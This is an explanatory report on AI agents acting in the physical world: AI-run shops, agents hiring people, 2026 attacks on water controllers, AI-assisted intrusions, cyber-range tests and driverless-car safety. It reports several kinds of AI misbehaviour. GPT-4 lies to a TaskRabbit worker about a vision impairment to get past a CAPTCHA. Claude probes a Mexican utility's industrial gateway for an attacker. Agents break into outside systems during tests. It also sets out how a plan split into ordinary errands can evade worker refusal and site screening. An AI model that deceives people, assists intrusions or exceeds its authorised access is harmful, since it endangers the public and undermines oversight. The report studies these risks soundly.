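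By late 2026, RentAHuman was selling services that any business might buy. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, offers sign campaigns, product testing, design comparisons and data collection, but doesn't list the number of completed jobs. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile hosted by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, the founders report using the service for "operational experiments like an AI-managed laundromat". They don't give the laundromat's location, revenue or results.

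### Shops with a model in charge

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has published much more about what happens when a model employs people. In spring 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling the model, acted as its wholesaler.

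The shop lost money. Anthropic's report on the project describes how employees talked the model into discounts and the model sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. The model also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and once said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Most of its mistakes had nothing to do with lacking a body, since a human shopkeeper who made them would have lost money too.

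A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone, because Anthropic had also given the model better software for tracking costs and made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The model still made odd decisions, such as offering someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

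Andon Labs then tried a real shop with real employees. According to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), in March 2026 the company rented premises in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and handed control to an agent called Luna. Luna chose the concept (slow living), the suppliers and the goods. It couldn't assemble furniture, fill shelves or mop the floor, so it needed staff. Within five minutes it had set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and written a job advertisement. About a hundred people applied, and Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call.

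Luna didn't volunteer that it was an AI. When one applicant asked why the employer's camera was off, Luna answered that it had no face because it was an AI. Many of the other applicants never realised they were talking to an AI.

Luna's hiring is better evidence of what agents can do than RentAHuman's profile count. Luna used the job sites that any shop would use and found people who turned up and did the work. An agent with money doesn't need a special marketplace to hire people, although in this case a company had signed the lease, funded the account and put the agent in charge.

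Luna's mistakes were different from those in Project Vend. It had its logo printed barely larger than a pea, then drew it differently each time, until Andon Labs' staff pointed out the problems. In August 2026 it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted.

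A café run by an AI agent called Mona opened in Stockholm in April. Mona's main obstacle was paperwork, because many Swedish businesses asked for BankID, a digital proof of identity that only a person can hold. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with a supplier that didn't ask for BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. The identity check limited Mona's choice of suppliers but didn't stop it from getting electricity.

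### When a person is a safeguard

Unlike a pump, a worker can refuse a task, ask what it is for, or tell someone about it. These protections fail in different ways.

A worker's questions help only if the AI agent answers them truthfully. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

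A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, so the story doesn't prove that an AI hired and deceived someone by itself, though it is often presented that way. GPT-4 also failed at the larger goal of the tests, which was to copy itself and keep itself running without help. But it did make up the excuse, and the excuse worked on someone who had asked the right question. Luna told the truth when an applicant asked about the camera, so whether asking helps depends on the model and its operators' instructions.

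A worker may learn very little even from an honest answer. A client who asks someone to phone a library and confirm its opening hours may want nothing more, but a burglar could make the same request about a shop. If one worker checks the hours, another photographs the back door and a third collects a parcel of tools, none of them has much reason to object. Mehta and Deshkumar regard this as one of the main attractions of such a marketplace for a criminal. Splitting up a plan also makes it harder for the site to screen listings. They wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly, but the rules detect openly suspicious features such as shared passwords and would miss a plan split into ordinary errands.

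People also apply for plainly dubious work. One listing sought workers to open email and phone accounts in bulk and drew 87 applications. Another client wanted someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews, and a related listing drew 72. These are applications rather than completed jobs, and some applicants may have intended to back out. People were willing to do such work before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an established site for online work, involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts.

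Refusal is an even weaker safeguard when an agent can ask many people. Suppose an agent sends a suspicious request to 30 people, as many as applied for the post office job, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 30 refuse is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so the agent will almost certainly find someone willing. But asking more people also makes the agent more likely to get caught, because any of them might report the request. If each person has just a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent.

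That holds only if someone reads the reports and can act on them. Y Combinator lists RentAHuman's team as three people. An agent that spread its requests over several sites would also leave each site with only part of the evidence, and workers who aren't suspicious won't file reports.

A persuasive AI agent could make the people it hires less likely to refuse a task or report it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more relevant here because people gave up money rather than just changing an answer on a questionnaire. But asking for a donation is normal and legal, and people who give more to a persuasive AI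 may still refuse to help it break the law, which the study doesn't test.

Pressure can also backfire. Adi's ten messages in a day put Rogers off the job, and he wrote that they gave him "the ick". In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in summer 2026, an agent pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

A software maintainer decides which changes go into a program that other people rely on, and usually understands the code well enough to judge a request. If the maintainer refuses, an agent can't turn to the next of 30 applicants, because few other people, if any, can approve the change. A trained assistant in a biology laboratory is similarly well informed and hard to replace. A courier with a sealed parcel doesn't know what is inside and is easy to replace. Soldiers and large workforces also have power because they can refuse together, unlike strangers hired one at a time for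 small errands.

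## Attacks on water plants and other control systems

An industrial controller can't refuse a command the way a hired worker can. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers got into the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Most of the confirmed cases involved equipment that staff use to monitor and control a plant remotely, including programmable logic controllers like the one beside the hypothetical town's pump. By 30 July, water companies in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI.

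For the Minnesota figure, the state's IT agency counted a water system as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone's water service had changed (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, 2026). The agency didn't yet know how many of the systems had suffered a disruption (The Hacker News, *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026).

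### What stopped working

The clearest physical effect was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. On Monday morning, public works staff noticed that the well supplying the city's water tower wasn't working properly. According to the city, as reported in CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*, the attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the pump had stopped and the crew took the plant offline while they looked for the cause. The city found no physical damage and no change in water quality.

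Other places had milder trouble:

- Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. Crews ran the system by hand until the connection returned on Tuesday afternoon.
- In South St. Paul, employees also switched to manual operation, and water and wastewater services continued without a break.
- Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to support its response, although its services kept running.
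- Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, all of which were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

The most serious effects that utilities reported to the FBI were flooding and loss of pressure. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains why pressure matters. Water normally pushes outward through any crack in a pipe, but when the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. A stopped pump can therefore make water unsafe even if nobody has interfered with the treatment. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight.

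The attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. If a controller only measured a water level, staff could no longer see the level, but if it ran a pump, they could lose the use of the pump as well. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites.

### Why the taps kept running

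Braham's staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, the mayor told CBS News (*U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). Nobody lost water, because the city's water tower typically holds about two days' supply and gravity feeds it into the pipes without a controller or a network. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours because it didn't know at first how long the repair would take.

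Stored water gave Braham time, but someone still had to fix the plant. Staff found the fault before any automatic alarm reached them, and the city concluded that the pump had been off only briefly. If nobody had been at work, the fault could have lasted much longer.

Most affected utilities kept running by switching to manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Manual operation is harder to keep up for a month than for a day. Utilities install remote controls partly because a small staff can't run every pump by hand.

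Local staffing also helped because each town had its own crew, so the crews could respond at the same time. This matters when an attacker can send commands to 30 plants in an afternoon. If a single contractor had looked after all 30, its employees would have had to drive from one to the next. Many small utilities already rely on contractors to set up their controllers, and the FBI and EPA warned that similar set-ups at several customers let attackers repeat a successful intrusion.

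### Iran as the main suspect

US intelligence officials considered Iran the likely culprit but hadn't reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's government. In mid-August, the federal government still hadn't officially named a culprit.

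The public evidence against Iran is largely the timing of the attacks and their resemblance to earlier hacking linked to Iran. Four days before the attacks, US agencies updated *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), a warning about hackers with Iranian links who were targeting industrial controllers. In 2023, a group with suspected Iranian ties broke into equipment at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made it display anti-Israel messages. But the methods used in Minnesota were simple enough for many other groups to copy, and investigators were also considering whether someone had tried to make the attacks look Iranian. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but outsiders can't check that claim.

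Later reports strengthened the suspicion but did not confirm it. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a description, given at the end of November by researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, of 18 months of preparation by the group suspected of the Aliquippa attack. The group's targets included American water utilities. This is good evidence that the group intended to attack such plants, but weaker evidence that it carried out these attacks.

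Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he couldn't recall another occasion when attackers had disrupted as many targets at once as they did in July. No investigator has publicly reported that AI played a part, and the alert from the FBI and EPA doesn't mention it. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, called the tactics unsophisticated: the attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, often with weak passwords or none.

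### Machines that software had already broken

Software damaged machinery long before language models existed. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that had reached the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that about a thousand centrifuges broke. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes the worm to the United States and Israel, as most accounts do, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

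The Stuxnet worm spread to many thousands of computers but damaged very little outside the one plant it targeted, because its designers wrote it to act only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. To damage that equipment, they needed detailed knowledge of how it would fail.

Attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which Western governments attribute to Russia, cut off customers immediately, because the grid had no stored supply like the two days of water in Braham's tower. In December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three electricity distributors and disconnected about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, another attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2015, engineers could drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand, because the attackers had disconnected the equipment without destroying it.

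Restarting a stopped plant is usually much easier than rebuilding a broken one. The attacks in Minnesota, like those in Ukraine, caused stoppages rather than lasting damage, although the Minnesota attacks affected far fewer people. Stuxnet did cause lasting damage, but it took a long and expensive effort against one target.

### Why a break-in rarely becomes a disaster

Someone who wants to damage a plant has to know how it works. An intruder who finds hundreds of numbers in the control system has to work out which one sets the hypothetical tank's water level, which values are harmful, and how the rest of the plant will respond. Much of this information is specific to the site and may exist only in old drawings, the contractor's files or the memory of a longtime operator.

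The attackers in July avoided this problem by locking operators out, which doesn't require knowing what a controller does. It also wouldn't have mattered that manufacturers give different names and addresses to the same kind of pump. This helps explain how one campaign could affect so many places. It also explains why the results varied so much, since an attacker who doesn't know what a controller runs can't choose whether the attack blanks a screen or floods a building.

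Hackers can also get into a control system and still be unable to operate the equipment. In 2013, a hacker working for an Iranian company got into the control system of a small dam near New York City. He could normally have used it to operate the dam's gate, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance. US prosecutors charged him in 2016.

Some equipment, such as a refrigerator, is so simple that an attacker needs hardly any knowledge of how it works. NDTV, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes an attack in Europe in which hackers remotely heated hundreds of supermarket refrigerators, some to 49°C, and spoiled the food inside. Complexity therefore protects places like chemical plants the most and ordinary appliances the least, although a warm refrigerator does much less harm than a chemical leak.

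Independent safety devices limit what an intruder can do, even one who knows the system perfectly. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller commands. An overflow pipe carries away excess water from a tank, and a float switch wired directly to the pump can cut its power. These devices aren't connected to the network, so no message sent over it can change how they work. An attacker could still cause a flood or a costly shutdown, but would find it harder to burst the tank.

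Other safety devices are computers. Large plants often have separate safety controllers that shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions. These controllers can handle more complicated hazards than a spring can, but they are independent only if nobody can reach them through the network. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down in response to the interference, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

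People on site also make a difference. McLaughlin reports that Chris Hughes, one of two operators at the waterworks in Cavendish, Vermont, is among those who think it might be difficult to poison a water supply remotely. A dosing pump can add chemicals only as fast as its motor allows, and operators regularly test the water. But conversations with security experts persuaded Hughes to take other possibilities seriously, such as a burst pipe.

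But operators can respond only to what they notice. The July warning from US agencies described altered controller programs that let equipment enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. Stuxnet hid its effects from operators in much the same way. A pressure gauge on the pipe or a water sample tested by hand gives a second reading that the attacker hasn't changed, but someone has to check it even when the screen looks normal.

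### Claude inside a Mexican water utility

If a lack of expert knowledge stops most intruders from causing serious damage, AI could matter a great deal, because language models are trained on many engineering manuals. The best public evidence comes from an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico. The unidentified attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using commercial AI models for much of the work. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help analyse those from the utility.

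Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports, based on the files, that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment. The attacker hadn't asked about industrial systems and showed no sign of understanding them. Claude recognised what the server was for and judged it an especially valuable target. It tried to get in by reading the manufacturer's documentation and testing many likely passwords.

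None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the plant's controls. Claude's contribution to the industrial side of the attack was therefore to identify the gateway and point it out to the attacker. Before AI, an intruder searching the office network for documents to steal might have come across the gateway without realising what it was.

The work was also unusually fast. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program to explore the network and revised it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. But the program relied on publicly known techniques, and Dragos concluded that the models had provided no new capability specific to industrial systems. Defenders already know how to block these techniques, but they may have less time to do it.

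The passwords failed, so Claude never reached the more dangerous stage of an attack, when it could have changed settings. We therefore can't tell from this case whether it understood the plant well enough to cause damage. Nor did anyone run the same intrusion without AI for comparison. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends, so a more frightening assessment of AI's abilities would have been better for its business. That makes its modest assessment somewhat more credible.

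Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, the Monterrey attacker needed no manual skill. Every step up to the controller took place on a computer, so the attacker could delegate the work itself to the model. The plant's own pumps would have carried out the physical action.

### Scripts for industrial controllers

By August, US agencies had found unnamed attackers using AI to write programs that could read from and write to Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers had disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Their targets included water and energy companies, chemical plants and food producers, and some of the affected models were designed for safety functions.

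The agencies concluded that the attackers were probably exploring plants and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes reconnaissance and testing and reports no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies didn't connect this activity to Minnesota, where the known attacks involved controllers from a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation.

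According to the warning, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. The agencies gave no figures, but the claim fits what happened in Monterrey. TechCentral.ie reports that Siemens said the warning involved no new vulnerabilities. AI seems mainly to have let more people exploit old weaknesses.

Even if AI helps only less skilled attackers, the harm could be serious, because so many old weaknesses remain. The United States has about 151,000 public water systems, and only about 420 take part in WaterISAC, the sector's group for sharing security information. Some of the others may have good security, and about two thirds of all the systems don't serve a residential community year-round. But if a lack of skilled attackers has protected many small utilities until now, AI weakens that protection by making those skills easier to acquire.

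### A simulated cooling tower

Researchers can use a cyber range, a practice network that nobody depends on, to test later stages of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A model has to complete all seven steps by itself to solve the range.

A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. An earlier version, which AISI tested in April, got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so its ability to attack the industrial part went untested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved AISI's other range, an office network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI reported no success for it on Cooling Tower.

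The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Still, the result shows that the model could sometimes carry an attack from a computer network through to simulated industrial equipment, which goes well beyond what Claude had achieved in Monterrey.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the Institute gave the model a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and failed attempts had no consequences. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). At a real plant the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might alert the staff, who could then disconnect the network. The Institute is adding active defences to its ranges for this reason.

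A simulation also contains only the machinery its designers included. It can test whether a model finds the right controller and sends it a harmful command, but it can't reproduce every undocumented repair at a 40-year-old waterworks. Solving Cooling Tower is therefore better evidence of skill with industrial networks than of the local knowledge an attacker would need to damage a particular plant.

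Still, models are improving quickly. In February 2026, the Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted. Few of these tasks resemble an attack on a water plant, but an attacker often has to get through an office network before reaching the plant, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed at that stage. Developers have released stronger models since May, so 3 out of 10 probably understates what the best ones can do now.

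In all of these results, someone had asked a model to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into the real systems of outside organisations without authorisation during tests. Neither company reported damage to industrial equipment, but an agent that leaves its test network could in principle encounter an industrial controller as easily as a web server.

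### Faster defence, slower repairs

Defenders can use the same abilities. In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce cyberattacks on a model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that security teams recreate an attack to find out whether their defences would detect and stop it. After they fix a weakness, they run the attack again to check that the fix works.

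The researchers built software that let Claude turn plain English instructions into a sequence of actions on the network. They estimate that it reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. In one run, a tool they had supplied failed, and Claude found another known method that did the same job.

The three-hour figure is promising but calls for some caution, because it comes from the laboratory's own estimate of how long the work would otherwise take, and Anthropic didn't report a timed comparison with human experts. It also doesn't show how long the researchers spent preparing the software and the model plant, though they could reuse both for later tests. Specialists ran the experiment, so it measured how much AI can speed up experts, not whether it could enable a novice to do the same work.

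A team with a tool that lets it test its plant every day instead of every few months will find more weaknesses, but an attacker with a similar tool can look for them just as often. Defenders have some advantages, since they can legally study their own plant, consult its drawings, and ask the person who runs it. But a small utility may have nobody with the time to set up such a test or read the results.

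Even a utility that finds a weakness may be unable to fix it quickly. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer first has to certify an update to a controller, and the operators may then have to shut down the plant to install it. Some old devices have no update available. AI can cut the time it takes to find a weakness from weeks to hours, but that doesn't shorten these delays.

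AI could help in the meantime by detecting attacks as they happen. Researchers at Vanderbilt University are working on AI agents that would defend water systems in real time, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such an agent would need to distinguish an attack from an unusual but legitimate command. If it blocked an operator's attempt to relieve high pressure, for example, it could cause an accident. An agent that only raised an alarm would avoid this danger, but someone would have to be available to respond.

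### The cost of disconnecting a plant

Many of the most useful protections don't involve AI. The FBI and EPA advised utilities to take controllers off the public internet, use strong passwords, practise running their plants by hand, and, where controllers have a switch that blocks changes to their programs, set it. These measures work much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the attacker's software. Even a model that guesses passwords faster than a person can't send a command to a controller that has no network connection.

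Few plants are completely isolated. Some need outside connections for maintenance, and a controller with no direct link to the internet may share a network with an office computer that has one. Claude was looking for this kind of path in Monterrey. The agencies therefore recommend that any necessary remote access pass through a single gateway that staff can monitor and control.

Isolation also has a drawback, which for small utilities is mainly the extra working hours. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote controls out of his own wastewater system because securing them would take too much time, money and expertise. After the attack, Braham disconnected its plant from the internet and began running it manually, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability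 of U.S. water systems* (2026). Someone now has to be inside the building to change anything, and the city's public works department has two employees.

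## Driverless cars and delivery robots

Driverless cars are the largest existing test of software that controls heavy machines in public. Each car weighs about two tonnes and moves among people who never agreed to be near it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has more than 4,000 of them in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo says they drive a total of more than 4 million miles a week.

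### From sensors to brakes

Like the hypothetical town's water tank, a driverless car depends on a control loop, but the car's loop has more steps. Many times a second:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and software identifies vehicles, people, lanes and signals.
2. The software predicts where everyone nearby will move over the next few seconds.
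3. It plans a path and a speed that keep clear of them and obey the traffic rules.
4. It converts the plan into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and the next scan shows the effect.

The tank's controller needs only the current water level, but a driverless car also needs a forecast of how nearby vehicles will move. A bad forecast leads to a bad plan even if the sensors work perfectly. In March 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, ran into a bus in San Francisco. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* reports that Cruise traced the crash to a wrong prediction of how a jointed bus moves.

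If the software can't find a safe way to continue, it should bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop where a crash is unlikely, such as at the kerb. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry's standard to specify how good that stop has to be. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that still needs a person ready to take over.

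Remote staff can help a stuck car by answering a question, such as whether a junction is clear, or by suggesting a way round an obstacle. The software on board keeps control of the steering and brakes, so a slow connection delays the car more than it endangers it. But Smith points out that the software may reject every suggestion, and that staff can't help at all if the network fails.

Someone on the street then has to deal with the car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to California's taxi regulator, describes how firefighters do this. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote worker can't move the car, the company may release control to the firefighters, who move it themselves.

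### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

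| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much smaller in rear-end collisions (88 compared with 169), which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The reduction has lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes.

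The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for streets other than freeways. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

The choice of benchmark has a larger effect in comparisons between cities. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The benchmarks for human drivers are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix. An error in the human figures could therefore change the percentages substantially, even if Waymo counted its own crashes perfectly.

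*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, is the best independent check. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, with duplicates removed, and counted the crashes that researchers judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. There were 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

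In San Francisco, however, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes, and in Austin it found 4 percent more, though from a small sample. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, which may explain part of the difference from Waymo's results. It had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale but says the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

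Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result might then mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the insurance company Swiss Re addresses the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in the newest generation of cars.

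Old cars therefore explain little of the gap. The average still includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. The average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how the cars affect its number of injuries, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. This makes the injury figures look better, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But whether an airbag deploys depends mainly on the force of the crash, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82 percent too, so empty seats can't account for most of the difference. Deaths are harder to assess because Americans average only a little over one road death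 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only a handful over Waymo's whole distance.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can be used as public relations to play down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. His point is fair, because a count of crashes does not include cases where a car blocks an ambulance.

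### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over out of traffic, depending on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, so the car, which had already stopped, moved toward the edge of the road and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

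The brakes, steering and motor did what the software commanded. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But Cruise's programmers hadn't adequately covered the case of a person lying on the ground in front of the car.

California's vehicle regulator ordered Cruise to suspend its driverless cars immediately, Just Auto reports, and Cruise then paused its driverless fleet everywhere. On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall for all 950 copies of the software. In American law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't require anyone to take a car to a garage. The company had written an update that would have kept the car stationary, and could install it on the whole fleet.

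Cruise had a fix within about a month, but it never resumed its driverless taxi service. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that its first written report of the crash had left out the dragging. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had gone out of business and had no cars on public roads. The crash record of a driverless fleet depends heavily on what its operator reports, so Cruise's omission is a reason to value checks like the one by IIHS.

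### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from when the fleet was small. As the power cut continued into the evening, the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

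Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote staff it had for each car, and its representatives declined to give the number at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Remote staff can quickly fall behind when requests increase. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, the staff can keep up. If each car sends two, the staff fall 400 requests behind in the first hour, and every unanswered request may leave a car standing in the road.

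According to the city's filing, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stoppages as cars. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of cases, but people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases. Smith noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

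The stalled cars also got in the way of the emergency services:

- Firefighters who arrived at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews.
- Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire.
- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

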